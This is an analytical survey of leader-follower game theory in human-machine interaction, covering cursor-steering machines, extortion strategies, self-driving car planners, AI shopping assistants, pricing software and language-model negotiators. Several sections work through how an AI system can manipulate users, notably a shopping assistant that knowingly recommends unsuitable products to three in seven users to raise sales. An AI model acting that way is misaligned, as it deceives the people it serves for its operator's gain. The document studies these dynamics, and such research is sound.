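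This follows from the cost formulas. If m is always −0.2, the person's cost is lowest at h = −0.2. If m always equals h, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. People could find this point just by noticing where the bar was shortest, without knowing anything about the machine. When people led in this game, the machine's cost did not rise, and their own fell by almost half.

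Chasnov and colleagues point out that two players who both use simple gradient descent would reach the Nash equilibrium at any combination of speeds. So people must have been doing something else, such as waiting to see where the bar settled after each move.

What people see also affects whether they lead. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two displays in a similar experiment. One showed only the person's current cost, as the size of a circle, and the other showed a grid of dots around the cursor, shaded lighter where the cost would be lower. Faster machines again moved play toward the outcome where the person leads, but the grid moved it back toward the Nash equilibrium.

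The extra information may have misled people. Each dot showed what the cost would be if the machine kept its current action, but a fast machine changes its action as soon as the person moves. Someone who follows the dots is therefore best responding to the machine's last action without accounting for how it will react. A person who sees only the circle has to try a move and watch the result, which includes the machine's response.

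### A machine that steers people to its own optimum

At its fastest setting, the machine used the response rule m = h. In two further experiments, each with a new group of 20 people, Chasnov and colleagues started with this rule and let the machine change it. The rule had the form m = Lh (plus a constant in one experiment), where the slope L determines how far the machine moves when the person moves. The machine revised L over ten rounds of two trials each.

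In one experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it by shifting its rule by a constant in one trial of each pair and comparing the results. When the rule has a slope of 1, the person should move 0.02 to the left for every 0.1 that m rises. The machine then chose the rule that would minimise its cost if people kept responding this way. That rule has a slope of about 1.17.

But people respond differently when the slope changes, so the machine's estimate was out of date as soon as the machine acted on it. The machine therefore did worse than if it had kept its original rule. In theory the process settles at a slope of about 1.35, where the machine's cost is 0.043 and the person's is 0.060. People's actions moved toward this outcome but did not quite reach it.

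In the other experiment, the machine adjusted its slope without modeling people. It tried two slightly different slopes, one per trial, and moved toward the one that gave it the lower cost. These adjustments shifted play from the outcome where the person leads to a point near the machine's optimum, where h and m are both 0.

A slope of 5/11 achieves this. At h = 0 and m = 0, a small move to the left would reduce the person's cost at a rate of 2/15 per unit if m stayed the same. But under the rule m falls too, and a lower m raises the person's cost at a rate of 22/75 per unit. Multiplying 22/75 by 5/11 gives 2/15, so the two effects cancel. Any larger move, in either direction, makes the bar longer. The person therefore does best at the point where the machine's cost is zero.

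A machine that could only fix a number in advance would gain much less. Its best choice would be m = −0.08, to which the person's best response is h = −0.16. The machine's cost would then be 0.016, compared with 0.020 in the Nash equilibrium. This reduction is a fifth of what the response rule achieves.

After ten rounds, neither player's actions differed significantly from the machine's optimum. But the p-values were 0.06 and 0.07, so a small gap probably remained, and the slope had not quite reached 5/11. Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when they started the machine with a slope of 0, gave it nine different targets, and used another type of cost formula, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one example.

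Whether the machine harmed people depends on the baseline, as with von Stackelberg's second firm. At the machine's optimum, a person's cost is 0.096, which is higher than the 0.080 they would have if they led but lower than the 0.144 in the Nash equilibrium.

The participants also had little reason to resist. They couldn't see the machine's action or its cost, they were told to keep the bar short, and they received $2 however well they did. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could counter such a machine by choosing rules of their own, and that the machine could respond by reasoning one level higher, but they saw no sign of this. The experiment shows that a machine can steer people who are minimising a cost someone has given them, but not how they would react if they knew what the machine was gaining.

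### Steering people to their own optimum

Similar methods can help people get what they want. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) consider a machine that shares the person's goal but isn't given a description of it. An exoskeleton, for instance, should minimise the energy its wearer uses when walking, but may have no way of measuring it. The usual approach is to estimate the person's cost function from their behaviour, which can be difficult and unreliable. Isa and colleagues' machine skips this step and looks only for the point where the cost is lowest.

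In the simplest version, the person again controls h and the machine controls m. Both have the cost ½h² + ½m², but only the person sees it. The machine keeps a guess of the best value for h and for m, and improves the guesses in two trials.

1. The machine holds m at its current guess and lets the person choose h. The person's choice becomes the new guess for h.
2. In another trial, the machine moves m up or down by the same amount as the person moves away from the old guess for h. The value of m that results becomes the new guess for m.

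The second trial works because the person can now change the machine's action by changing their own. Suppose the machine correctly estimates that the best h is 0 but estimates that the best m is 0.6, when it is really 0. If the person stays at 0, the machine stays at 0.6 and the cost is 0.18. If the person moves to −0.3, the machine moves to 0.3 and the cost falls to 0.09, the lowest the person can achieve under this rule. The machine then uses 0.3 as its new estimate of the best m. Each repetition halves the error, so ten repetitions reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size.

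Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting points, and the machine's guesses rapidly approached the true optimum. The method also worked in three groups of 20 people in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. The cost function was unusually convenient because the best h was the same whatever the machine did. Isa and colleagues say the method also worked in pilot experiments with the cost functions from their earlier studies, but they don't give details. They caution that they gave people a cost to minimise, whereas in most real uses nobody knows exactly what a person is trying to achieve.

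This machine steers people much as Chasnov and colleagues' machine did, by varying how strongly it reacts to them and measuring how they respond. That machine used the responses to change its rule and reach its own optimum, while this one uses them to move toward the point that people's choices reveal to be best for them. A person who sees only the bar or the circle would find it hard to tell the two machines apart.

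### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

People can resist more easily when they know what the other side gets. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found response rules that fix the relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. With an extortionate rule, a player keeps its gain above the 1 point for mutual defection at some multiple of the opponent's. A program can gain three times as much as its opponent with the following rule, which uses only the result of the last round.

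| Last round | Program's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Program's gain minus three times the opponent's | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works because it ties changes in the program's cooperation to the fourth column. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, each change is the program's chance of cooperating in the next round minus what it did in the last. After mutual cooperation, the program goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. After a round in which only the opponent cooperated, it goes from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change is the fourth column divided by 26. Over many rounds, the changes must average zero, because the program's rate of cooperation can't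 rise above 1 or fall below 0. The fourth column therefore averages zero too, so the program's average gain is exactly three times the opponent's.

An opponent who only wants points does best by always cooperating. The program then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points a round, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the opponent averages about 1.91. If the opponent always defects, the program eventually does the same and both get 1.

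A generous rule links the players' payoffs similarly, but its baseline is the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation. If the players average less than that, the program bears more of the shortfall than the opponent. If the opponent always cooperates, both get 3.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with extortionate and generous programs. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous programs. People punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this reduced their own earnings.

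We can learn much about people only from the comparison with the generous programs. An extortionate program's rule ensures that it will beat its opponent in the long run if there is any gain to share, so winning doesn't show that people gave in. The rule also means that an opponent loses less by resisting than the program does. At three to one, an opponent who gives up one point makes the program lose three. Someone who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game likewise gives up a little and makes the proposer lose more.

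Extortion might still work if people had longer to learn that the rule will never change, or if they knew that their opponent was a program that wouldn't change its behavior when punished. A player who is sure that the rule is fixed has no reason to keep refusing except pride or fairness. Fairness never came up in the cursor experiments, where people saw neither the machine nor its gains.

### Treating drivers as followers

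Drivers constantly influence each other, for instance by edging into a lane until someone makes room. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed a planning method that lets self-driving cars use this influence. Earlier planners predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way, which led to timid driving. The new planner treated the human driver as a follower who would respond to whatever the car did.

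In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) describe this type of planner as one calculation inside another. For each sequence of actions the car could take, the inner calculation finds the driver's best response. The outer calculation then chooses the sequence that gives the car the best result, given that response. The car has to know or estimate what the driver values, such as speed and avoiding a crash.

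Sadigh and colleagues' car performed several manoeuvres that the researchers hadn't specifically programmed. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to send them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The team's user study suggested that real people respond to such moves roughly as the planner predicts.

Sagheb and colleagues note that the planner's calculation assumes the driver can see the car's next several actions in advance. On a real road, drivers see only what the car has done so far and have to guess the rest. The car also isn't committed to any action if it can still brake, so it leads only to the extent that drivers expect it to keep going.

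Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that drivers try to influence the car as well as respond to it. A planner that ignores this will be too aggressive. For example, if its model implies that drivers will always brake to avoid a crash, it will treat cutting into a small gap as safe. But a driver who expects the car to brake may not slow down.

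Fisac and colleagues' planner works on two levels. It uses a simplified game that covers a longer period, in which each side can influence the other, to guide a more detailed plan for the next few moments. The planner also allows for drivers who don't always choose the best action.

Another response is to let the driver's role change. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) consider a car and a human driver approaching an intersection. Each may act as a leader, who expects the other to yield, or as a follower. The follower assumes that the other vehicle will do the worst thing possible and chooses the safest action in that case, which usually means giving way. It therefore doesn't best respond to an announced plan. Both vehicles can act as followers, so that each waits for the other, or both as leaders, which is dangerous.

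In this model, the driver watches the car to judge which role it has taken and tends to adopt the opposite one. The car can therefore persuade the driver to yield by moving as a leader would, within limits that keep the risk of a collision low. He and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, against a driver who followed their model. Unlike the simpler planners, their model captures the source of the car's advantage, which is what the driver believes about its next move.

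### Influence that wears off

If people learn how a car behaves, they may stop responding as its planner predicts. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that used a leader–follower planner like Sadigh and colleagues' to slow people down. Each participant met the car 36 times, split equally among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or pass.

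The car's influence faded in both groups. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often on the highway and at the intersection. They rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In all three settings, the people with steering wheels got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised without the other car until they could reach expert scores, so better driving is unlikely to explain much of the change.

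This car may have lost its influence faster than most would. Its objective was to hold people up, and they scored points for making progress, so they had good reason to look for a way past it. Drivers might keep making room for a car that is only merging and delays them by a second or two. People in the simulator also lost only points if they crashed, so it was easier for them to test whether the car would give way than it would be on a real road.

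Sagheb and colleagues define influence more narrowly than Dahl defines power. Under their definition, a robot influences someone only if it changes how the person acts and also does better itself. A car that makes drivers more aggressive and does worse as a result has changed their behaviour but hasn't influenced them.

They argue that a robot has to predict how people's responses will change if it is to preserve its influence. Their model represents both a person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the rules by which that strategy changes. For example, a driver might yield to the robot car until it has cut in too often, then start accelerating to block it. The robot can't observe the strategy or the rules directly, so it estimates both from what the person does. It may then decide not to cut in today because this would make the driver less likely to yield later.

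They compared this planner with the simpler one on simulated drivers who switched roles. The drivers began as followers, started to act as leaders if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, this planner slowed the drivers more and caused fewer collisions than the simpler one.

The planner already knew that drivers could switch between these two roles, so that result shows the value of a correct model more than the ability to find one. Sagheb and colleagues also tested their approach with people, 11 of whom interacted with a drone and 20 of whom drove alongside a simulated car. Over more than 25 encounters, the approach kept its influence better than earlier methods. It hasn't been tested with the much greater variety of drivers in ordinary traffic.

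### When people bully the car

A car that always gives way has the opposite problem, because people who know it will stop for them can take the right of way whenever they like. In effect, the car follows an announced response rule that benefits other road users but not its passengers.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, using an online game with a one-lane bridge. A person and a self-driving car approached from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds it took to cross.

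For 18 participants, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if someone drove at it. For another 37, it was equally cautious until the person bullied it by forcing it back or blocking its way. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and held the person up for 18 seconds, leaving them with at most about 2 cents. If they respected the right of way after that, the car cooperated again.

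About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. The table shows what the others did.

| | Bullied once | Bullied more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car | 0 | 16 |
| Car that punished bullying | 14 | 17 |

Everyone who discovered that they could bully the cautious car did it again. One called the car "completely submissive". Punishment stopped almost half of the bullies after a single offence, and most of the rest after a few more. This is more direct evidence of deterrence than the airport police could collect, because the experimenters could count every offence and compare how people behaved with and without the threat of punishment.

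The punishing car also sounded its horn, both while someone was bullying it and throughout the round of punishment. In early trials without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the horn's effect from the delay's, though participants mostly mentioned the delay when explaining why they had stopped. A threat deters people only if they connect the punishment with what they did, and the horn probably helped them do so.

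People accepted this treatment much more readily than Hilbe and colleagues' participants accepted extortion. In the group that faced punishment, 85% said the car had driven fairly, about the same as the 91% who said so of the cautious car. They also rated their own driving as fair far more often (73% compared with 32%). The car punished people only for breaking a rule they already recognised, and it did not try to go out of turn.

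The designers had to limit the car to get this result. To calculate the punishment, they chose the car's best strategy among those that held the person's expected earnings below a cap. Without the cap, the car's Stackelberg strategy in a single round is to cross first every time, whoever has the right of way.

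## Do AI services lead their users, or do users lead them?

A company that offers a chatbot trains the model at great expense, fixes its parameters and releases it. Users then find out what the model is good for and adapt how they use it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore models AI companies as leaders and the user as a follower. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model responds to anything the user writes. This is a response rule, like a threat or a promise, but it controls the information the user gets.

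The description fits a model that stays the same and remembers little between sessions. Collina and colleagues expect it to fit less well as AI agents remember more and change over time. It already fits poorly for services such as video feeds, which may adjust after every click while their viewers' habits change slowly.

### Persuading users with a recommendation policy

Collina and colleagues build on a model of persuasion that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. One agent, the sender, can learn something that another agent, the receiver, would like to know. Before learning it, the sender commits to a policy for what to tell the receiver in each case. The receiver knows this policy, gets the message and does whatever seems best.

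Suppose a shopping assistant can tell whether a product suits a user. The product suits 30% of users. Buying it is worth 1 to a user it suits and −1 to anyone else, so a user buys if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on every sale. The table shows what happens to 100 users under different policies.

| When the assistant recommends the product | Recommendations to users it suits | Recommendations to other users | Sales | Users' average gain |
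|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only when it suits the user | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Always when it suits, three times in seven when it doesn't | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Always | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The company does best by misleading three in seven of the users whom the product doesn't suit. A recommendation is then right exactly half the time, which is just enough to make people buy. With any more false recommendations, users would stop trusting the assistant and sales would fall to zero. Similarly, the leader in the two-by-two game plays B just often enough to keep the follower playing R.

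Users gain nothing on average from this policy, because the 30 good purchases and the 30 bad ones cancel out. They don't lose anything either, since they could always ignore the assistant. But an honest assistant with the same information would have given them an average gain of 0.3, and the company's policy eliminates that gain to make extra sales.

In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) break the sender's commitment into three parts: choosing a policy in advance, telling the receiver truthfully what it is, and then following it. Without commitment, the model becomes cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Once users trust the assistant, the company would like it to recommend the product to everyone. Users who expect this ignore the recommendations, and the company sells nothing. The ability to commit therefore adds 60 sales per 100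 users.

Lin and colleagues point out that the receiver might be able to commit too. Suppose users could commit to ignoring the assistant unless it recommended the product only to people the product suited. The company would have to choose between 30 sales and none, so it would make the assistant honest, and users would get the full 0.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that the sender in the usual model has two advantages, knowing more and proposing first, and that most of its leverage comes from proposing first. Millions of separate users would struggle to commit together, but a large employer choosing an assistant for its staff might manage it.

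### Can users see the policy?

Collina and colleagues assume that the user sees every company's conversation rule before deciding how to respond. They acknowledge that real users observe these rules only indirectly, by knowing which product they are using and how it has responded to them and others in the past. Users therefore have to infer the rule from a sample of the product's behaviour.

This works better when the deviation they need to detect is larger. Someone who follows the shopping assistant's advice on many similar products can count the disappointing purchases. Under the company's best policy, half of the recommended products disappoint. If the assistant secretly began to recommend everything, 70% would. After about 25 purchases, that difference would be twice the typical random variation, so a regular customer might notice it.

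A smaller deviation is much harder to detect. Suppose the assistant recommends the product to half of the users it doesn't suit, instead of three in seven. The share of disappointing purchases rises only from 50% to 54%, and detecting this equally well would take almost 700 purchases. In the meantime, the company makes 65 sales per 100 users instead of 60, and users lose 0.05 on average by trusting the assistant.

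Reviewers and auditors can detect smaller deviations by pooling many people's experience. But if the service personalises its answers, one person's experience may be a poor guide to another's. The company might also change the model, its instructions or its filters partway through a test. Publishing a language model's parameters would help outsiders run tests, but nobody can tell just by reading them how often the model will recommend a bad product.

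A company can lead even if users observe it imperfectly, as the work on noisy and occasional observation showed. A company that expects to keep its customers for years also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to avoid deviations that people would notice but little reason to avoid those they wouldn't.

### Competition between providers

Collina and colleagues ask whether competition can protect users when no company shares their interests. Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff when the user takes action a and the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for company i's payoff in the same case. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

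|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

Some weighted average of the companies' interests has to match the user's, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. No single company's interests need to be close to the user's.

For example, a doctor might consult several medical AI models, each sponsored by a different drug company. All else equal, each sponsor prefers better treatment, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Each extra sale for one company is lost by another, so averaging the sponsors' preferences can cancel these biases and leave only the shared interest in good treatment.

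In one version of the model, the user evaluates every company's AI and then relies on the one that serves the user best. Collina and colleagues prove that, in every Nash equilibrium among the companies, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would provide, minus 2ε.

To see why, suppose the shopping assistant is joined by a second one, owned by a rival seller that profits when users don't buy the product. Both companies also care about users' gains. Their interests in the sale are equal and opposite, so these cancel out in the average of their payoffs, which then matches the users' interests exactly.

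1. Suppose users are getting less than the 0.3 that honest recommendations would give them. Either company could then attract them by making its assistant honest.
2. Honest recommendations would lead to 30 sales per 100 users.
3. If there are currently more than 30 sales, the rival seller would gain by making this change, because sales would fall and users would be better off.
4. If there are 30 or fewer, the company that earns the commission would gain, because sales would not fall and users would be better off.

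So until users get honest recommendations, one of the companies has a reason to change its policy. Likewise, in the general proof, if no company wants to switch to the policy of a perfectly aligned provider, that switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs, so it can't help the user by more than 2ε.

Adding providers doesn't help users if they all have the same bias. Suppose both companies earn a commission on the same product, whichever assistant the user consults, and care more about the commission than about users' gains. Neither wants to be more honest than the other, because that would only reduce sales. Both can keep misleading three in seven of the users the product doesn't suit, and users again gain nothing.

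That result depends on Collina and colleagues' assumption that companies care about what the user does, regardless of which AI model the user consults. If only the company whose assistant the user chose earned the commission, each company could win users by being slightly more honest than its competitor, and they would push each other toward full honesty.

The guarantee also holds when the user consults all the models before each decision, provided that a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to their best action. Collina and colleagues prove a weaker version for users whose mistakes follow the quantal response model, but it requires further assumptions about how each side's information overlaps.

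#### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AI models could match someone's preferences better than any single model. For ethical judgements, they used a language model as the "user" and prompted it to judge 1,000 scenarios with everyday common sense. They used 100 rewordings of the prompt to represent imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single system.

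A repeat of the test used film ratings, with the average ratings of real viewers as the target. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%, but a simple average did worse than the best single system. On opinion surveys, combinations of nine language models generally came closer to individual Americans' answers than any one model did.

These results show that different models' errors can partly offset each other, but none of the simulated systems had anything to sell, so the results don't show that companies' commercial interests offset each other too. The tests also measured average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and circumstances. A combination that matches the user closely on average could still provide only a weak guarantee.

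Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider improved the user's outcome significantly.

These simulations assume that the companies reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised, because real companies would be playing a game whose equilibria are very hard to compute. The analysis also assumes that users correctly interpret everything the models say and that all users want the same thing. If users want different things, the companies' interests may average out to match some users' interests but not others'.

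### When users lead

A chatbot with fixed parameters leads because it changes more slowly than its users, like the bank that revises its credit-scoring rule once a year. Zrnic and colleagues developed this idea in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021). They add that an institution can choose whether to lead or follow by choosing how often to update. In some standard cases, both the institution and the people do better when the people lead.

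*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) applies the same order of play to recommendation algorithms. Users lead by adopting a policy about which items to open. The algorithm has learned from a lot of data how different kinds of users behave, and it recommends whatever should keep the current user engaged longest.

In Shirali's model, leading a recommendation algorithm isn't easy for users because they don't spend the most time on what they value most. A deliberate part of the mind decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. For example, someone who wants calm music while working might also like a singer whose songs are distracting. If she opens one of those songs, she keeps listening, and the algorithm learns to recommend more of them.

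Suppose she stays for ten minutes with the singer and five with calm music, but gets a benefit of 8 from the singer and 10 from calm music. She has to refuse the singer more than half the time to make calm music the more profitable recommendation, because otherwise the singer still brings an average of at least five minutes per recommendation.

How much she loses from this depends on the other users. If enough of them share her preference, the algorithm predicts that people like her will refuse the singer, so it starts with calm music. She then never has to refuse anything, and her policy works like a threat that is never carried out.

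If most users prefer the singer, the algorithm recommends the singer first, and she can reveal that she is different only by refusing. She gives up 8 by refusing once. The algorithm then identifies her type and recommends calm music, so she gains 2 on each later recommendation. She needs four of these to offset the loss, so she benefits from steering the algorithm only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead.

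In general, if the rewarding content is worth r_b and the tempting content r_a, the user has to look more than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

recommendations ahead. In the example, this is 10/2 = 5. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10. A user who looks less far ahead accepts whatever the algorithm recommends. Shirali observes that the algorithm then aligns her with its own objective, even though she is formally the leader.

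A button for expressing disinterest can reduce what a user gives up by leading, even if clicking it reduces her payoff. Suppose the click reduces it by 1. She can now open the singer's songs about half the time and click the button to show she doesn't want more. At the first recommendation, she gets 4 on average from the music and loses 1 for the click, whereas refusing would give her nothing. The horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

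Shirali's results are theoretical. They assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The leaders in the model are types of user rather than individuals. One person's refusal is informative only because the algorithm has seen similar people refuse before, so an individual can't lead by inventing her own policy.

The model takes as given that the company has already chosen to maximise engagement. Users refuse songs they would enjoy because they know how an engagement-maximising algorithm will react. If the company can commit to a different objective, it can change what users do. Users can therefore lead the algorithm within a session, while the company leads users by choosing the algorithm.

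### How pricing software commits a seller

A company can also lead by automating its reactions. In the earlier price game, two firms that choose at the same time each charge $40 and sell 40 units.

Suppose firm 1 sets its price once a week, while firm 2 uses software that immediately switches to the best response. Firm 1 can count on this reaction, so it leads with a higher price. Firm 2 follows with a lower price and earns $2,500, compared with firm 1's $1,800.

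Firm 2 can do better still by programming its software to always match firm 1's price. Suppose buyers will pay at most $100. Firm 1 can no longer win customers by cutting its price, because firm 2's price falls with it. Firm 1 sells 40 units at any price up to that limit, so it charges $100, and each firm earns $4,000. Firm 2 leads through its response rule even though it sets its price last, and buyers pay two and a half times as much as before.

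The rule works only if firm 2 sticks to it. Once firm 1 charges $100, firm 2 could earn $4,900 by charging $70 and selling 70 units. Software helps firm 2 keep to the rule if the program runs without intervention and managers rarely revise it. The commitment is weaker than a contract because firm 2 can rewrite the program, but firm 1 can test the rule by changing its own price and watching how firm 2 responds.

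Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices every hour, while others changed them only once a day or once a week. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones' price changes and tended to charge less, as in the example with the weekly price. Brown and MacKay's model implies that pricing algorithms like these can raise prices without any agreement between the firms. The pattern fits this explanation, but the retailers also differed in other ways that could affect their prices.

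Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred from changes in pricing patterns when German petrol stations had adopted pricing software, then compared profit margins before and after. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at stations without them, which suggests that the software affected competition and didn't just help stations predict demand. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. The results don't show whether the programs followed fixed rules that rivals understood or learned over time not to undercut each other.

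### Bargaining between language models

When companies use language models to negotiate, each side can have its own automated agent. If the other side can respond with a counteroffer, making the first offer gives an agent much less power than committing does.

In the standard model of alternating offers, the advantage of proposing first can be small. Suppose two sides are dividing a sum of money, and each values a deal in the next round at 90% of the same deal now. If the proposer can expect a share s, the other side could reject the offer and get s by proposing in the next round, which is worth 0.9s to it now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9s and keeps s = 1 − 0.9s, so s is about 53%. This is only about 5 percentage points more than the other side gets.

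In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a product for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. If the buyer had no private information, the standard bargaining model would predict a difference of about 8 points, averaged over the levels of patience used in the study.

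Patience mattered much more. The researchers told both agents how much each side valued later rounds. Buyers got 70.9% when they were much more patient than sellers, and 40.2% when sellers were much more patient. Theory predicts a wider range, from about 91% down to 13%, so the models stayed closer to an equal split.

Patience can also be a form of commitment. A company can instruct its agent to bargain as if delay did little harm, even when delay harms the company a lot. Liang and Xu distinguish the patience in the prompt from the company's real patience, and treat the prompt as a strategic choice. An agent bound by such instructions resembles Schelling's negotiators who have no authority to concede. In these experiments, however, the other agent always knew the patience setting. A real counterpart might be unable to verify it, in which case the agent's behaviour would have to convince them.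 Liang and Xu also found that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

The choice of model also affected the division. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers' average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Agents in the lowest capability group agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them, while the strongest models never did so in the main experiment. The usual assumption that a follower best responds would poorly predict how those weaker agents bargain.

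#### Did proposing first pay?

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results with three older Gemini models. Each played a buyer negotiating the price of a camera with another language model. The table shows the average price the buyers paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
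|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Two of the buyers paid about $10 and $21 less when they proposed first than when the seller opened at $520, but the third paid about $10 more. All three paid more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. Oh and colleagues see this as anchoring, in which an opening number influences later offers even though it isn't binding. Anchoring could give the first proposer an advantage without any commitment, but it could also hurt a buyer that opens too high.

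Making proposals was far more valuable to a bargaining agent when only that agent could make them. Lin and colleagues had copies of OpenAI's o3 bargain repeatedly over an information policy. Honest information would give each side a payoff of ⅓. The proposer could get at most ⅔, which would leave the other side with nothing. When the same agent always proposed, its average payoff was 0.66. When the agents took turns, the one whose proposal was finally accepted averaged 0.49. Each version had only 12 runs, and the models were prompted to be rational and self-interested, so this is a better test of the theory than of how a deployed assistant would treat its users.

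#### Negotiations with people

The bargaining experiments by Liang and Xu, Oh and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues included no human opponents. In Oh and colleagues' research, people only judged which of two finished negotiations was better.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and models bargain in separate groups. The 216 human participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player valued the colours differently. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of programs designed for the game.

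In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the highest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer equal numbers of chips, while the language models often made generous offers that other models readily accepted. The specialised programs asked for more than they gave. Other players often rejected their proposals, yet groups of these programs achieved the largest gains overall, up to 80% of the maximum in some versions of the game.

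These results don't show how a person would fare against a language model, because each type of bargainer faced only its own type. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might become more aggressive once they learn that a model tends to concede. A company that deployed such a model with fixed parameters would be committing first, but to a policy that its customers could exploit, much as drivers took advantage of the cautious car on the one-lane bridge.

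In one experiment that Liang and Xu describe, Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with suppliers run by a language model. The model reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but it needed explicit guidance about the lowest profit it should accept in order to behave stably. That guidance is a response rule under which the model rejects any offer below that profit. The rule could give the supplier a bargaining advantage if the retailer knew about the limit and believed that the model would keep to it.

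## What do leader–follower models leave out?

A leader–follower model of a retailer bargaining with a supplier's language model takes as fixed what the retailer wants and which other suppliers it could turn to. It assumes that the retailer bargains alone, treats the supplier and its language model as one agent, and does not address whether the supplier's terms are fair. Each of these simplifications can hide power or assign it to the wrong party. Researchers have corrected some of them, as they did the assumption that followers never make mistakes.

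### Influence on what people want

In a leader–follower game, the leader changes what the follower does, but the follower's payoffs stay the same. The model therefore leaves out the kind of power that the political theorist Steven Lukes considered most effective, in which one person shapes what another wants, so that the other complies and no conflict ever arises. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power, after winning open conflicts and keeping issues off the agenda.

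In the original two-by-two game, the follower gets 1 at TL and BR and 0 elsewhere, and the leader's favourite outcome is TR, which gives the leader 4. Suppose that before the game starts, the leader changes the follower's preferences so that TR is worth 2 to the follower. The leader then plays T and the follower plays R without any commitment. Someone who saw only this new game would see two players agree on the best outcome and reach it. The value of commitment is zero, and Görlach and Motz's measure of power can't be calculated because it requires the players to disagree. Yet the leader has gained as much as the best response rule could have given it, and the follower has dropped from 1 to 0 by its old preferences.

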